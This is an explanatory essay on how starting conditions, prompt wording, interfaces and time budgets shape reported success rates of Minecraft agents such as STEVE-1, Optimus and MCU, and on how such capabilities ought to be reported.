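# How starting conditions and prompts shape what open-ended embodied agents appear able to do, and how to report it

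## What it means to say that an agent can do something

An open-ended embodied agent is a system that acts in a real or simulated world through a body, such as a robot arm or a video game character, and accepts instructions that nobody fixed in advance. Because users can ask it for almost anything, developers tend to describe it by listing things it can do, such as collecting wood, opening a drawer or finding a cave. Such a list omits most of what determines whether the agent will succeed. An agent that fells a tree within seconds in a forest may wander a desert for ten minutes without finding one, and rewording a request may turn a failure into a success even though the agent hasn't changed.

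### Minecraft in brief

Much of the research on these agents uses Minecraft, a game in which the player moves through a world of cubic blocks, breaks them, picks up the material and builds with it. The game has no required goals, which suits agents that take arbitrary instructions.

Minecraft generates each world from a number called a seed. The same seed produces the same world, so two agents can start in the same surroundings. Worlds are divided into biomes, regions such as forest, plains, desert and ocean, each with its own resources. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a desert typically has no trees, so a player who starts there lacks planks even for wooden tools. However, the wiki's entry on deserts lists two sources of logs, abandoned mineshafts and the outposts of hostile characters called pillagers. Wood is therefore rare in a desert, but it would be false to claim that nobody can get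 it there.

The player carries items in an inventory. One row of it, the hotbar, holds the items ready for immediate use. The player crafts items from other items, and the useful ones form a chain in which later items depend on earlier ones. *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) splits the request for a wooden pickaxe into five steps: chop a tree for logs, make planks, make a crafting table, make sticks, and make the pickaxe. The player can mine stone with a wooden pickaxe, iron ore with a stone pickaxe, and diamonds with an iron pickaxe.

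Success rates fall along this chain. In *Optimus-1*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested an agent in which a language model plans and a controller operates the mouse and keyboard. They ran each task at least 30 times on different seeds. The agent succeeded in 98.6% of attempts at wood tasks, 92.4% at stone, 46.7% at iron and 11.6% at diamond. Ten human volunteers succeeded only 17.0% of the time on the diamond tasks, so much of the drop from iron to diamond comes from the tasks and the test conditions.

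### Success as a probability

Two attempts from the same start can end differently, so the thing to measure is a rate. A compact way to write it is

p(success | task, starting state, prompt, interface, budget)

where the bar means "given". The expression stands for the probability that the agent succeeds once all five items on the right have definite values. Getting wood shows what each of them does.

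The task defines what counts as success, such as having one log in the inventory or ten. In the Optimus-2 tests, an early video-trained agent, VPT, averaged a score of 2.6 on log collecting when it took text prompts, compared with 11.0 for its successor STEVE-1 and 15.0 for Li and colleagues' new policy. All three might well pass a test that asked for a single log, but a test that asked for ten would separate them.

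The next term is the starting state, which is everything true of the world and the agent when the test begins. An agent that starts in a forest can usually see a tree, while one that starts in a desert may be hundreds of blocks from the nearest. The starting state also includes the agent's inventory. If the task is to have a log, an agent that starts with one has already succeeded, unless the task specifies a newly collected log. Published comparisons do not always hold the starting state fixed. In the Optimus-1 tests, Optimus-1 began with an empty inventory, while two rivals, DEPS and Jarvis-1, began with tools. That difference favoured the rivals, so it cannot explain why Optimus-1 did better, but it prevents the size of the gap from being a clean measure of how much the agents differ in ability.

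The prompt is the instruction given to the agent, either in words or as a short video of the goal. "Get wood" leaves the agent to work out how, while "Walk to the nearest tree and keep hitting the trunk until it breaks" spells out the steps. In a desert, even the longer prompt is useless, because the agent would first have to be told to leave the desert. Li and colleagues give a similar case, in which an agent in a cave has to catch a fish. A planner that can't see the agent's surroundings has no reason to include the crucial step of leaving the cave to find a river.

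The interface is what the agent observes and which actions or tools it may use. Optimus-2 receives images of the game and sends mouse and keyboard signals 20 times a second. Other agents write code that the game runs. If the interface includes a ready-made command that walks to a tree and chops it down, an agent in a forest can get wood with one correct line of code. Its success is then little evidence of whether it could steer the player to the tree itself.

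Last, the budget limits the game time, real time or number of steps. A few hundred steps may be enough in a forest, but an agent in a desert has to reach another biome first. When Optimus-1 completed a diamond task, it took about 23,000 steps on average, or 19 minutes, so a typical success would have counted as a failure under a ten-minute limit.

### Three answers from one set of results

The following example is invented. An agent has to collect one log within a fixed time, with an empty inventory and the same controls throughout. It starts either in plains with a few scattered trees or in the middle of a desert, and it receives either a short prompt or a long one. Suppose its true success rates are these:

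| Starting biome | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plains | 20% | 80% |
| Desert | 0% | 0% |

The agent collects wood 80% of the time under the best of the four combinations of starting state and prompt, 0% under the worst, and 25% on average, since (20 + 80 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25. All three figures are correct, but each corresponds to a different meaning of "can collect wood". If s stands for the starting state and q for the prompt, with the other terms fixed, the best case is the maximum of p over all pairs (s, q), the worst case is the minimum, and the average is a weighted average.

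The average needs the most care because it depends on weights that somebody has to choose. The 25% treats the four combinations as equally common. If nine starts in ten were in plains and every user wrote the long prompt, the average would be 0.9 × 80% = 72%, with no change in the agent. An average such as "the agent gets wood 25% of the time" is therefore close to meaningless unless its weights are stated. Someone who controls the wording but not the starting place would mix the operations, averaging over starting places and then picking the best prompt. If the two biomes are equally likely, the long prompt gives 40% and the short one 10%.

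The first figure supports an existence claim: the agent succeeds from at least one starting state with at least one prompt. This is a very weak claim. A program that pressed keys at random would eventually break a log, but no one would list woodcutting among its abilities. A threshold on the probability of success helps exclude such cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, defines capability by the probability of success under a limited computing budget. A task counts as feasible only if that probability reaches a lower bound δ, which separates stable capability from lucky guesses. Below a second, tiny bound ε, success is practically impossible, and between the two bounds results are unsteady. With δ set at 50%, the invented agent has the capability in plains with the long prompt, falls in the unsteady region with the short prompt, and has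 no capability in the desert.

If the record of the attempt is accurate and the check for success worked, one success proves an existence claim, which says only that the agent's success rate under those conditions is above zero. Later failures do not change this. One success does not establish that the rate is 80%, or even 5%.

Failures support much narrower conclusions. A thousand failures in the desert are no evidence about how the agent would do on plains, and failures with the short prompt don't test the long one. Even under the conditions where they happened, a few failures don't show that the agent can't succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all of five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Confidence intervals show how much a run of failures rules out. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats a single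 failed test item as inconclusive, because the failure may come from a random slip, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer. The paper judges capability by stable behaviour across "capability slices", which are groups of test items that share structured conditions. Each cell in the table above could serve as a slice.

To show that something is impossible, a tester needs a different kind of argument, usually from the rules of the world. For example, the rules don't let an agent mine a diamond with a stone pickaxe, so a tester doesn't need to run trials to know that it will fail. The opposite claim, that an agent succeeds under all conditions, is easy to refute. If it means success every time, one failure refutes it. If it means a success rate of at least 90% everywhere, a tester needs only one place where the rate is clearly lower, such as the desert.

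### Preconditions and initiation sets

The idea that an action is applicable only under certain conditions is much older than agents that follow open-ended instructions. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a program that plans for a robot by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The paper defined each action by its effects and its precondition, the condition under which the action is applicable. For example, the precondition for pushing a box from place m to place n is that the robot and the box are both at m. The effects are a list of facts to delete (the robot and the box are at m) and a list of facts to add (the robot and the box are at n).

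When a precondition is unmet, the program makes it a new goal and looks for an action that would achieve it. If the robot is not yet beside the box, the program plans a walk to the box. In Minecraft, "chop a tree" has the precondition that a tree is within reach, so in a desert the new goal is to reach one. An unmet precondition therefore shows only that the action is unavailable now. Whether the agent can still complete the whole task depends on whether it can meet the precondition within its budget.

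This scheme fits learned agents badly in two ways. An action in STRIPS always has its listed effects when its precondition holds, but the invented agent fails one time in five in plains even with the better prompt. STRIPS also relies on a person who knows the robot to write down the preconditions, whereas testers have to discover them for an agent that learned from videos of play. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) gives a method for producing such descriptions for an agent whose workings are hidden. It proves that the learned descriptions are sound, meaning that from any state that meets a capability's precondition, some sequence of steps open to the agent leads to the stated result. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) extends the approach to settings where the same action can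 have different outcomes. Its method queries the agent in a simulator and discards every candidate description that the responses contradict, ideally until one remains. It first learns which outcomes are possible, without their probabilities. The method works with a given vocabulary of facts, so if that vocabulary has no term for "tree nearby", the precondition that matters for wood cannot appear in the descriptions.

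In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced "options" in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* to treat long activities, such as opening a door, as single choices. An option has three parts: a policy that selects the actions, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set that lists the states in which the agent may begin. For opening a door, the initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. For a robot that docks with its battery charger, it might contain only states in which the charger is in sight, so the designer need not define the docking behaviour for other states.

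An initiation set specifies where an activity may start, but starting there doesn't guarantee success. A robot can see its charger and still miss it. The framework also allows for two other things that decide success. An option can time out after a set period, which gives it a time budget. One option can also follow another, but the second runs only if the first ends in a state within the second's initiation set. The same problem arises when a user chains prompts, giving an agent one instruction for each step of a longer task. If "chop a tree" ends without a log, the agent can't complete "make planks".

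### Success by accident

A high success rate under stated conditions can still mislead. For example, an agent that walks forward and hits whatever is in front of it, regardless of the prompt, would collect plenty of logs in a dense forest when asked for wood.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin built an account of model capability around cases like this, with language models as their main example. They describe the usual view as saying that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some background conditions, such as a way of prompting. Their account adds a conditional: under some background conditions, the model must reliably succeed at the task when aiming at the task is the best explanation of what it produces. They call this aiming "trying", but don't assume that the model has a mind.

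They also propose a test for it, in which the output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. A model told to answer 57 to every question will correctly answer 57 when asked for 23 + 34, but it will give the same answer for 24 + 34, so it was not adding. The forest agent fails in the same way, because it goes on collecting logs when asked for dirt.

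Under the conditional analysis, the invented agent can collect wood if 80% counts as reliable and its behaviour passes the test for trying. Because one favourable set of conditions is enough, the analysis gives the best-case answer with accidental successes excluded. Someone about to start the agent in a desert would learn little from it.

The main difficulty for this analysis is a model that never tries. Suppose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt it. Training would then seem to have removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the analysis implies that it has an ability nobody can bring out. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and point to a repair from the philosophy of action, which requires that the model actually have some action open to it that, if tried, would typically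 lead to it doing the thing in question. They leave open which test of trying would suit agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. A measured success rate avoids the puzzle because an agent that never heads for a tree scores zero whatever the reason. But this also means that a zero doesn't show whether the agent lacks the skill or has it but hasn't yet been given a prompt that makes it try.

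## STEVE-1: a list of abilities with a column for preconditions

STEVE-1 is a Minecraft agent that follows written instructions and short video clips. An appendix to *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) lists tasks the agent can do, with the prompt to use for each and any precondition the researchers knew of. To get wooden planks, for instance, the agent must already have logs.

STEVE-1's tasks are as simple as digging a hole or hitting a cow, and later agents have gone far beyond them. A year later, Optimus-1 sometimes managed to mine diamonds. STEVE-1 is still a good case to study because the paper reports enough about its prompts, starting states and results for a reader to check the list of abilities against the tests.

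### How a sentence becomes key presses

STEVE-1 builds on two earlier models. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, an agent trained on the many Minecraft videos online. Those videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the team used a small amount of labelled play to train a model that infers the actions, and applied it to the videos. They then trained VPT to predict a player's next action. VPT therefore does what players commonly do, such as running around and exploring. It takes no instructions. According to Lifshitz and colleagues, a variant that also received text tended to act the same way regardless of the text.

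The other model, MineCLIP, came out in 2022 and was trained on Minecraft videos paired with transcripts. It converts a sentence, or a clip of 16 frames (less than a second of play), into a list of numbers called an embedding. Text and video that match get similar embeddings.

Lifshitz and colleagues used recorded play to train VPT to pursue goals. They picked a moment up to 200 steps ahead in a recording and computed the embedding of the 16 frames that ended there. They then trained VPT to predict the actions the player took on the way to that moment, given the embedding. Any later moment can serve as a goal, so nobody had to label the recordings. The resulting network, called the policy, chooses STEVE-1's mouse and keyboard actions.

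The policy expects the embedding of a clip, so a written prompt needs translating. MineCLIP embeds the text, and a small network called the prior turns that into the embedding of a clip that might show the goal. If y is the text, z the visual goal and τ the behaviour that follows, then

p(τ, z | y) = p(z | y) · p(τ | z)

where p(z | y) is the prior and p(τ | z) is the policy. The text appears only in the prior, which means that the policy never receives the words themselves. Two prompts that mean the same to a person can produce different visual goals, and the agent will then behave differently. A user can also skip the prior by supplying a clip.

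Small details of the goal can greatly change what STEVE-1 does. When a goal clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. Many of the clips automatically matched to text for training the prior had this flaw, so the team replaced them with clips from slightly later in the same recordings, which were more likely to show the block breaking.

*MineDreamer* (2024), which introduced a later agent with the same kind of policy, notes that STEVE-1's goal also does not depend on what the agent currently sees and stays fixed throughout an attempt. The prompt "chop a tree" therefore produces the same sort of goal in a desert as in a forest.

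Even after this training, the policy often fell back on VPT's habits. The team countered this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each step the policy scores the possible actions twice, with the goal and without it. These scores, called logits, determine how likely each action is, and STEVE-1 combines them like this:

logits = (1 + λ) · f(o, z) − λ · f(o)

Here o stands for what the agent has observed, f(o, z) for the action scores with the goal, f(o) for the scores without it, and λ (lambda) for the strength of the guidance. At λ = 0 the agent uses the scores with the goal unchanged. Higher values favour actions that score higher with the goal than without it.

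In an example with invented numbers, hitting a tree trunk scores 2 with the goal and 1 without it, while walking on scores 3 either way. At λ = 0, walking on scores higher, 3 to 2. At λ = 6, hitting the trunk scores 7 × 2 − 6 × 1 = 8 and walking on scores 7 × 3 − 6 × 3 = 3, so the agent will most likely hit the trunk.

Performance peaked at a λ of about 5 to 7 and then declined. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance (λ = 0). Someone who tested the same network only at λ = 0 would have concluded that it was bad at collecting wood. Testers therefore have to report λ, even though a user who only types prompts may never see it.

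### Thirteen tasks and ten worlds

The test suite has 13 tasks. Eleven are short: dig a hole, get dirt, look at the sky, break leaves, get wood, collect seeds, break a flower, explore, swim, go underwater and open the inventory. The other two, building a tower and crafting wooden planks, need materials, so the team gave the agent one prompt to gather them and another to use them.

Each attempt lasted 3,000 steps, or 2.5 minutes of play. For the short tasks, the team ran each prompt once in each of ten worlds, using the same ten world seeds for every prompt so that no prompt got easier worlds than another. For some tasks they took the result from the game, as the distance travelled or the largest number of logs, seeds or dirt blocks the agent held at any moment. For the others they used MineCLIP to measure how closely any moment of the attempt resembled the goal.

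With text prompts, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without instructions. Compared with the variant of VPT that takes text, it collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood. The figures for that variant came from Baker and colleagues' tests, in which attempts lasted five minutes, longer than STEVE-1's. The extra time favoured VPT, so STEVE-1's lead is real, but the ratios are not an exact measure of it.

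The starting biome also affects such numbers. *MineDreamer* reran part of this suite but started every agent in the biome that best suited the task, such as a forest for chopping trees. The paper describes this as a departure from the original tests, made to remove the luck involved in finding a tree. Its own agent averaged 24.3 logs, 1.4 times as many as STEVE-1, which puts STEVE-1 at about 17. In the Optimus-2 tests, STEVE-1 averaged 11.0. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, so the biome may not explain the whole gap, but neither number shows how much wood STEVE-1 collects regardless of set-up.

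Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of the 13 tasks, but they don't say what success rate counts as robust or which task failed. The best evidence on this comes from the eleven short tasks, for which they watched the videos and judged each attempt themselves. With clips as prompts, the success rate was 100% for digging, getting dirt, looking at the sky, getting wood, exploring and opening the inventory. It was 80% for swimming, 70% for leaves, 50% for seeds, 40% for going underwater and 20% for flowers.

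The two tasks with chained prompts had success rates of 50% (tower) and 70% (planks). Of all 13 tasks, nine had success rates of at least 70%, eleven at least 50% and twelve at least 40%. The headline claim of "12 of 13" fits these rates only if "robustly" can describe a task that the agent fails more often than it completes. The team may have used another criterion, but the claim doesn't mean that the agent nearly always completes twelve tasks. It also doesn't extend to other tasks, and the team chose the eleven short ones because an agent can finish them early in the game.

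Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 69%, and five out of ten with anything from 19% to 81%. These tests therefore don't show that STEVE-1 is better at collecting seeds than at going underwater.

The same check also recorded what the agent did when it had a different goal. It explored in every attempt when the clip showed exploring, and also when the clip showed swimming. It opened the inventory every time the clip showed the sky. It broke leaves in 90% of attempts when the goal was wood, but in only 70% when the goal was leaves. Some overlap is natural, since a player often has to clear leaves before cutting down a tree. Still, a 100% success rate at exploring is weak evidence that the agent was following the prompt.

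### The list, row by row

The published list covers more than the 13 tasks. The table below gives it in slightly shortened form and adds a last column that sorts the preconditions by type.

| Task | Prompt | Precondition | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven short tasks | The best of the tested prompts for each | Grass and flowers: works best if the current biome has them | Biome |
| Make a tower | "build a tower" | Building blocks in the hotbar | Inventory |
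| Craft wooden planks | "make wooden planks, craft wooden planks" | Logs | Inventory |
| Place torches, a crafting table or planks | "place torches" and so on | The item in the hotbar | Inventory |
| Make a crafting table | "make a crafting table" | Planks | Inventory |
| Break stone | "mine stone, go mining, get stone" | None given | None |
| Get cobblestone | "mine stone, go mining, get cobblestone" | A pickaxe in the hotbar | Inventory |
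| Create a wooden pickaxe | "craft a wooden pickaxe, make a wooden pickaxe" | Facing a crafting table that is already in place, with the materials | Position and inventory |
| Hit a sheep, pig or cow | "kill a sheep" and so on | Close to the animal and looking at it | Position |

The top row lists eleven tasks in one entry but gives a precondition for only two kinds of target, grass (which yields seeds) and flowers. Lifshitz and colleagues add that breaking flowers is less reliable than the rest. Getting wood depends on the biome just as much, because it requires trees, and swimming requires water. Because the row doesn't list trees as a precondition, a reader might expect the agent to get wood from any starting point, even a desert without trees.

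The tower, the planks, the crafting table and placing items all depend on the inventory. These preconditions mostly follow from the rules of the game, since no player can place a block they don't have or make planks without logs. But a human player can move dirt from elsewhere in the inventory to the hotbar in a second or two, so if STEVE-1 needs the blocks to be in the hotbar from the start, that reflects a limit of the agent.

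The two entries about stone have nearly the same prompt but different preconditions. In Minecraft, a player can break stone slowly by hand but needs a pickaxe to collect cobblestone from it. The entries therefore differ in the agent's starting inventory and in what the tester counts as success. The blank cell for breaking stone could mean either that the agent needs nothing special or that nobody identified what it needs.

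The pickaxe entry has the most demanding precondition, because the agent must already be looking at a crafting table. The game's rules require only the materials and a table, so a player with the materials could walk to a table twenty blocks away and use it. Similarly, a player has to be near a cow to hit it, but in the animal entry the agent starts there. Both preconditions remove the need to find something and go to it.

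Distinguishing these two sources of preconditions is useful because a better agent could do without those that come from STEVE-1's limits, but every agent has to meet those set by the game, at the start or along the way.

Several entries also depend on others. The tower entry points to the prompts for digging or getting wood, and the planks entry points to the prompt for wood. But the list has no entry for making sticks, which a wooden pickaxe requires, or for walking to the table and facing it. It therefore doesn't establish that STEVE-1 can make the pickaxe from an empty inventory, even with a person choosing every prompt.

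The list omits success rates, the number of attempts, and the time allowed. Each entry is only a claim that the agent succeeded at least once under the listed conditions, so "create a wooden pickaxe" could stand for nine successes out of ten or for one lucky recording. The paper does report rates for the tower and the planks, but in those tests the agent began without the materials and received video clips instead of the listed text. A fuller planks entry would need measurements taken under its own listed conditions.

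### Why the list is only a subset

Lifshitz and colleagues say that the list covers only part of what STEVE-1 can do. They call evaluating open-ended agents an unsolved research problem, because capability depends strongly on preconditions, prompt engineering (the search for wording that works) and "our own ability to come up with varied and challenging tasks".

Preconditions and wording affect whether the agent succeeds at the tasks researchers test, while the remark about the researchers' own ability concerns tasks they didn't think of. STEVE-1 accepts any sentence, so no team could try them all, and a task may be missing from the list only because nobody tested it. Readers therefore have good reason not to treat the list as complete.

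The team also reports that STEVE-1 cannot obtain a diamond or build a house, and that it struggles to craft an enchanting table, a bookcase or a boat. These failures, too, hold only for the prompts and starts they tried, but the training gives a separate reason to expect failure on the long tasks. Training goals were never more than 200 steps away, about ten seconds of play, so the policy did not learn to do anything longer from a single goal.

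When a list is presented as a subset, critics can't fault it for omissions, so it can contain only the abilities that looked best. They can only dispute individual entries, and an entry without a success rate is hard to dispute because a single success is enough to make it true. The preconditions make entries easier to test by specifying the starting state, but a sceptic still doesn't know how many successes to expect.

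Independent checks of STEVE-1 were difficult at first. In 2023 nobody could run it in MineDojo, a Minecraft simulator for testing general agents, because the two used different sets of actions. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by writing a program that translated STEVE-1's actions. Later benchmarks also tested the agent from more varied starting states.

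### What a change of wording does

The clearest evidence on prompts in the STEVE-1 paper is a count of the dirt that the agent collected after five different instructions:

| Prompt | Average dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
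| The long prompt quoted below | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The long prompt, "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt", yielded almost three times as much dirt as "get dirt", with the same agent in the same ten worlds. The intervals for the two prompts are far apart, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference, even with so few attempts. (The impossible lower limit of −0.2 arises because the interval is symmetrical around a very small average.) Longer prompts also yielded 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds.

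The reason the long prompt works is less clear. Lifshitz and colleagues say that it is more specific, but most of it repeats the same request in other words. The phrase "a ton of dirt" does ask for a large amount, whereas one block would satisfy "get dirt", so part of the improvement might come from asking for more. If the test had been whether the agent ended up with at least one block of dirt, the results for the two prompts might have been much closer.

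The way the team chose these prompts limits what the comparison can show. Each short prompt either came from earlier work or was the first one they tried. For the long prompts, they strung together terms related to the task, as users of image generators often do. The prompt for seeds ends with "run around in circles getting seeds from bushes". Nobody searched systematically for prompts, so 26.7 shouldn't be read as the most dirt that STEVE-1 can collect, or 9.2 as what a typical user would get. The results show that wording can change the outcome by a factor of about three, but not how well STEVE-1 would follow requests from people who know nothing about prompting it.

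Jiang and Lu ran a test closer to that case, in which they used three verbs to tell STEVE-1 to kill farm animals. The agent started in plains with a diamond sword and with cows, sheep, pigs and chickens nearby. With "kill", it succeeded in 6% of attempts for cows and 14% for sheep. With "combat", the rates were 0% for cows and 6% for sheep. With "hunt", it never succeeded for any of the four animals, although few English speakers would see much difference between hunting a cow and killing one in this setting.

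These low numbers do not contradict the entry for hitting cows in the published list. Jiang and Lu required a kill, which takes at least two blows against an animal that runs away, and they gave the agent 500 steps. Their agent started near the animals but not necessarily facing one. Their translation of the actions may also have reduced STEVE-1's performance. The comparison between verbs is more reliable than the rates themselves, since all three verbs used the same translation.

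Researchers who built on STEVE-1 treated good wording as part of the system. *MrSteve* (2024), which adds a memory of places and events, uses handwritten prompts for each task, such as "cut a tree" for logs and "kill cow" for beef. This is reasonable engineering, but the results then depend on the prompt writer's knowledge of which wording works as well as on the agent.

Users can prompt STEVE-1 with a video clip instead of text, and in the original tests clips often worked better. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that the prior may lose some of the text's meaning and that a clip demonstrates the behaviour more precisely. However, they had picked each clip by hand, after searching a tenth of their recordings for close matches, to make sure it clearly showed the task. Video's advantage therefore comes partly from human effort that the short text prompts did not receive.

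Lenzen, Raut and Melnik (2024), in *STEVE-Audio*, prompted the same policy with sounds, such as the noise of someone digging. They left the policy unchanged and trained only the parts that turn a sound into a visual goal. Over ten seeds, with two minutes per attempt, the agent collected 8 times as much dirt with sound prompts as with text prompts and 1.8 times as much wood, but only 0.7 times as much cobblestone. They did little tuning of any of the prompts, so a better text prompt might have closed part of the gap.

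Their ratios also imply that text prompts yielded about 3.6 times as much wood as video prompts, given that sound yielded 6.4 times as much as video. For sand, seeds and leaves, video did better than text. The rule that video works better than text therefore depends on the task, and probably on the particular clip. Placing dirt sounds much like digging it, and sound prompts generally did much worse than text or video when the task was to place a block.

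### One prompt or two

When Lifshitz and colleagues asked STEVE-1 directly to build a tower or make wooden planks, it almost never succeeded. They then tried prompt chaining, in which they first gave the agent a clip of someone gathering dirt or wood, then switched to a clip of the final task after a fixed number of steps (half the attempt in the examples they describe). The success rate rose to 50% for the tower and 70% for the planks.

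This is mostly because the agent starts without materials, and the clip for the final task shows less than a second of building or crafting, without showing how to get the blocks or logs. The first prompt meets the precondition of the second, much as the STRIPS planner turns an unmet precondition into a new goal. But here a person did the planning, which required knowing that planks come from logs, choosing the order of the prompts and deciding when to switch. The claim "STEVE-1 makes planks 70% of the time" is accurate only if it also mentions that help.

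The 70% is also a lower limit on how often the agent crafted planks once it had logs, at least in these tests and with a clip as the prompt. An attempt could succeed only if the agent gathered logs and then turned them into planks, so if it sometimes failed to find wood, its success rate with logs in hand was higher than 70%. The paper doesn't state how many attempts the 50% and the 70% are based on. When the *MineDreamer* team reran these tasks, they used 50 attempts each and counted a tower only if it was at least seven blocks high, a threshold that the original paper doesn't give.

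With enough training, direct prompting sometimes worked, and the agent gathered logs and built a small tower after a single prompt. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect this was because the clip happened to show a tower made of logs. If they are right, the agent gathered logs because of a detail that nobody meant as an instruction.

### The wrong animal

One of STEVE-1's most common mistakes is to do something close to what the prompt asks for. If the clip shows someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. They also see an advantage in it, because a clip will often show blocks or animals that the agent's surroundings lack, and doing something similar may then be better than doing nothing. The behavior is harmful when a cow is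 available and the agent punches a sheep instead. They noticed that such mistakes became rarer with more training data, but didn't measure their frequency.

The entry for hitting animals has the precondition that the agent is close to the cow and looking at it. In that position the cow is probably the nearest animal, so an agent that always hits the nearest animal would pass. The entry is true, but it is not evidence that STEVE-1 can tell a cow from a sheep. To test that, a tester would have to put a sheep nearer than the cow, then repeat the trial with the animals swapped.

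Jiang and Lu came close to such a test. They placed a llama, a horse, a spider and a mushroom cow near the agent, named one as the target, and ended the attempt as soon as any animal died. When the target was the llama, STEVE-1 killed it in 2 of 100 attempts. Those two were 6.3% of its kills, which implies about 32 kills in all. When the target was the spider, it succeeded in 73% of attempts, and 93.6% of its kills were correct. Jiang and Lu suspect that STEVE-1 inherited from VPT a habit of killing certain creatures, including spiders, so the spider result may not show that it was following the instruction.

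An automatic score can hide this kind of error. MineCLIP compares what is on the screen with the goal, and punching a sheep looks a lot like punching a cow. Jiang and Lu also found that its score doesn't rise consistently as an agent approaches its target, and agents they trained on it tended to stand at a distance and stare at the animal. MineCLIP can fail to distinguish hitting a cow from looking at one, which is a good reason for people to watch the videos, as the STEVE-1 team did.

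The same confusion appeared with materials. Jiang and Lu started STEVE-1 by a river with a shovel and ended each attempt when it collected either sand or dirt. It succeeded in 75% of attempts when asked for dirt and 11% when asked for sand. In roughly 80 of the 100 attempts at sand, it collected dirt instead. A tester who checked only whether the agent had dug something up would have put its success rate at collecting sand above 90%.

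## MCU and MineExplorer: varied starts and unstated prerequisites

The STEVE-1 team listed what their agent needed at the start of each task, but many starting states can meet the same precondition. For example, the bed needed for a sleeping task can be in an open field or in the corner of a furnished house, and an agent that succeeds in one setting may fail in the other.

MCU (Minecraft Universe) is a test framework that varies such details. An early version appeared in 2023. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has 3,452 short tasks and uses a language model to write the starting states.

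### How a language model sets the scene

The basic unit in MCU is the atomic task, which Zheng and colleagues define by its goal alone. "Mine stone" is the same atomic task whatever the weather and whichever tool the agent holds. Because the goal doesn't specify a starting state, the framework draws one, s₀, from a distribution that depends on the task, P(s₀ | task), before each attempt.

GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, generates the starting conditions. It receives the task with some worked examples and replies with Minecraft cheat commands, which can give the player items, create animals, place blocks and change the weather. In the example for "mine iron ore", the commands give the agent a stone pickaxe and put iron ore a few blocks away. They also add coal ore and a wooden pickaxe, which is useless for iron, because the instructions call for one or two additions that are related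 to the task but unnecessary.

Under those instructions, GPT-4o must also supply more than enough of every tool and material the task requires, and place animals and anything else it summons within four blocks. The surplus allows for the model's mistakes with numbers. GPT-4o must not supply the target item itself. It then reviews its own commands, which should catch errors such as summoning only cows for a sheep hunt, and the simulator runs them to check that they work.

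For tasks that need a particular place, the team collected coordinates of suitable locations in each world, such as a stony shore for climbing a mountain. Some starts also include random items copied from inventories in recorded human play.

Users can join atomic tasks with "and" or "or". They can also remove the starting supplies. For example, "Craft a stone pickaxe from scratch" is an ordinary crafting task with the initial tools removed. Joining tasks at random produces some requests that few players would make, such as "Find melon AND mine lodestone OR craft a wooden pickaxe".

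Atomic tasks also come in simple and hard versions, which have the same goal but different starts. In one sheep hunt, the agent has a diamond sword and the sheep is five blocks away, while in another it has a wooden sword and the sheep is eight blocks away. Both distances break the four-block rule, so the rule evidently isn't strict. Other hard versions add bad weather or misleading objects.

### Scoring a recording

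MCU uses GPT-4o to score recordings of the attempts because a program that can count logs in an inventory can't easily detect whether an agent has decorated a cave. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task, which for a house include whether the agent built walls, a roof and a door. It then looks at every thirtieth frame, or one every 1.5 seconds of play, and gives scores between 0 and 1 on six dimensions, including efficiency and creativity.

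Task progress is the dimension closest to success. It isn't a success rate, because an average of 0.5 could mean the agent finished half its attempts or got halfway every time.

To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues had 20 experienced players compare recordings from a set of 500. In 236 pairs where a player had called one recording better, GPT-4o's preferences on task progress had an F1 score of 84 (F1 measures accuracy, and 100 is perfect). MineCLIP, the model that scored some of the STEVE-1 tests, got about 35. The 91.5% agreement in the paper's abstract is an average over all six dimensions, so it overstates how well the scorer rates progress. The scorer also did much worse on crafting (62) than on exploring (100). The check left out pairs that the players called a tie, so it didn't test whether GPT-4o would favor one recording when players found them equal.

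The players also rated single recordings. Their ratings of task progress had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's, compared with 0.83 between people. That is good agreement, but correlation only shows that two sets of scores rise and fall together. A scorer that rated every attempt 0.2 too high would still have a perfect correlation. MCU scores are therefore stronger evidence of which agent did better than of how well either did.

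### How VPT, STEVE-1 and GROOT fare

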